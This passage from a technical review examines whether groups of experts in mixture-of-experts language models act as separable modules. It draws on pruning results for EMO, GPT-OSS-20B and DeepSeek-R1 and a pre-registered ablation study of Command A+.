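The EMO paper describes the full EMO model and the full standard mixture as equal in performance, which is slightly generous to EMO. EMO scored 42.8 on MMLU, compared with 42.4 for the standard mixture, but it was 0.8 to 1.9 points behind on the other four groups of tests.

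To build a small model for one subject, the researchers run sample questions through the full model, rank the experts in each layer by their average router probability, keep the highest-ranked ones and delete the rest. A single sample prompt is enough if it includes a few solved examples. The table gives average MMLU scores without fine-tuning, using a different set of experts for each of 16 subject areas. The last column is for a standard mixture trained with the pool rule only during the final 50 billion tokens.

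| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Pool rule added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 16 experts, EMO loses about 3 points, while the standard mixture loses about 15, leaving it close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model in the last column used the pool rule for only about 5% of its training, yet with 32 experts it loses 3.5 points, compared with about 10 for the standard mixture. This is encouraging for developers who already have a standard mixture.

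The averages leave out MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category. In a version of EMO trained on 130 billion tokens, small sets of experts did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch, but did as well or better on specific subjects. This fits with the experts having specialised, but it also means a small set is a poor choice for general use.

EMO's routing follows subjects too. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by which experts processed them. EMO's clusters matched subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews, while the standard mixture's clusters were grammatical. They also compared average expert use across 24 kinds of web page. Most pairs of page types had a similarity above 0.6 in the standard mixture but below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers.

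These tests show that a small group of experts is enough for the model to handle a subject, but not that the model needs that particular group, because the deleted experts might have done the same work. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children. To support that, they would need to remove those experts and check that the model gets worse at that content and at little else.

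They also did a preliminary test of updating the model in parts. They fine-tuned a set of 32 experts outside the full model, then put it back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but by less than the set had on its own.

### Standard mixtures that survive pruning

Some larger mixtures lose much less quality than the one Wang and colleagues trained when a developer keeps only a subset of the experts, so their conclusion that standard mixtures "break" does not apply to every model. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, removed half the experts from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, without retraining it. Its average translation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.930. When they removed 69% of the experts, it fell to 0.859.

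In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025), Dong, Peng and colleagues did the same with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 routed experts per layer. They used 25 examples from each domain to choose which half of the experts to keep. The table gives average scores on eight tests in areas including mathematics, code, medicine and finance.

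| How the researchers chose the 128 experts to keep | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full model, all 256 experts | 67.2 |
| At random | 17.4 |
| Most often used | 31.6 |
| Highest total router weight | 56.5 |
| Router weight and size of the expert's effect | 66.6 |

How often the router used an expert was a poor guide to that expert's importance, as Engmann and colleagues also found. However, they concluded that redundancy among experts makes most ways of choosing them work about equally well, whereas here the choice mattered a great deal. The results probably differ because other experts can make up for one that is missing at a single token, but not for half of them missing at every token.

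With only a quarter of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 77.1 to 72.8 on a mathematics competition, but from 92.7 to 26.6 on a medical exam. How far a developer can prune a standard mixture therefore depends heavily on the task. The standard mixture trained alongside EMO still performed poorly with the best method in the table, so the model's size or training must matter as well.

### A pre-registered test of six groups of experts

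Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, made the most careful attempt to find out whether groups of experts are separate modules. They studied Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters, which uses eight of 128 routed experts per token plus one that is always active. The test was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses before removing anything. It had four steps:

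1. Record which experts the router uses for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.
2. For each, choose the 16 experts whose use is most distinctive of that kind of text.
3. Block those 16 experts, so that the router has to choose others, and measure the rise in loss on every kind of text.
4. Compare the result with blocking 16 experts chosen at random, about ten times.

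A group counts as a module if blocking it harms its own kind of text by more than the random average plus two standard deviations, and harms every other kind at most a third as much as its own. The main results compare languages only with other languages and capabilities only with other capabilities.

| Group | Rise in loss on its own text | Random threshold | Largest rise elsewhere | A third of the rise on its own text |
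|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | 0.03 |

Blocking any group of experts except general reasoning makes the model worse at predicting that group's own kind of text. Blocking the Arabic experts, for example, raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. A harder test is whether blocking a group harms only its own domain. On these figures, Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass, although Spanish passes by only 0.002 and code fails by only 0.009.

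The finding that only Arabic is a module depends on a stricter rule that allows for the uncertainty from testing on 80 to 150 texts of each kind. Under this rule, a group must still pass when its effect on its own kind of text is at the low end of the 95% confidence interval and its effect on other kinds is at the high end. The pre-registered rule used the measured effects without their confidence intervals, and three of the six groups pass it. A group that fails the stricter rule may still be a module, but the evidence is too uncertain to call it one. The clearest example is mathematics, whose largest effect on other kinds of text is less than a quarter of its effect on its own.

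The result for Spanish depended on the test text. On passages from FLoRes, a translation dataset, blocking the Spanish experts harmed performance in Spanish and little else, but on Wikipedia articles it also harmed performance in Arabic.

The results for mathematics and code depended on the metric. When Salomone and colleagues measured how well the model predicted correct solutions, the mathematics experts looked fairly separate. When they had the model solve problems, blocking those experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and by 11 on a general exam. Blocking the code experts did not change the share of programming problems solved, but it made the model much worse at predicting the text of both programming and mathematics problems. The accuracy tests were very small, with only 25 problems in mathematics, so the 16-point drop represents four problems.

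The researchers first ran the test on a compressed version of the model, then repeated it at full precision. Arabic was again the only group to satisfy the stricter rule, and Spanish now narrowly failed to satisfy the plain one.

The method may miss real modules because the researchers seem to block experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so each group may combine relevant experts in some layers with irrelevant ones in others. The researchers checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where they found the clear separation between language and task experts that earlier work had reported. But this result is about routing, so it does not show that the blocking test would detect a module.

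They also blocked up to 32 of the experts most shared across all kinds of text. Accuracy on the general exam fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden drop. By contrast, Wang, Xu and colleagues severely damaged a smaller model by suppressing a few busy experts in one layer. Heavily used experts therefore seem essential in some models and replaceable in others.

### Ablations that found clearer specialisation

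Dong and colleagues also removed only the experts that ranked in DeepSeek-R1's top 128 for one domain and for neither of the other two.

| Experts removed | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Code only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Removing each group of experts lowered scores in its own domain by 8 to 12 points and in any other domain by no more than about 2. All three groups would be selective under Salomone and colleagues' one-third rule. The comparison favours DeepSeek-R1, because Dong and colleagues excluded experts that several domains share and did not compare these removals with random ones. The mathematics test is also a competition with only 30 questions. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that some large mixtures have experts that matter mainly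 to one domain.

Whole experts may be too coarse a unit for measuring specialisation. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons inside the experts of six models. They ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the output and took the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons on average, while different domains shared 15% to 24%. The neurons for one domain were spread over experts that also served other domains. If that is typical, deleting a whole expert would harm several domains even when the neurons inside it are fairly specialised.

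The researchers then switched off the top 10% of neurons for each domain. Without the code neurons, all six models scored almost zero on two programming tests. Switching off the same number of neurons at random lowered scores by at most 16 points on any test. But they tested each altered model only on tasks from the matching domain. A model that had stopped working entirely would also score zero on programming, so the results show that programming depends on the code neurons, but not whether other abilities depend on them too.

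Even one expert can visibly affect a model's predictions. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes switching off a single expert in one layer of a model with an unusual router. This reduced the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

### What this means for separately trained experts

The experts in Command A+ had no assigned domains, so their weak separation is not evidence that experts trained on a single domain fail to specialise. In DEMix and BTM, where each expert trained on one domain, removing an expert made performance much worse on that expert's domain.

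The results become more relevant to separately trained experts once developers train them together. During BTX's joint training, the code expert became the most used expert for mathematics, so an expert's original domain no longer reliably indicated its role.

The methods also apply to any merged model with a learned router. To show that an expert is still a separate module, a developer would need to remove it, test the model in every domain on more than one set of texts, and compare the damage with the damage from removing another expert of the same size. Routing figures are not enough to show this, because Nexus sent most code tokens to its code expert and still lost much of that expert's ability.
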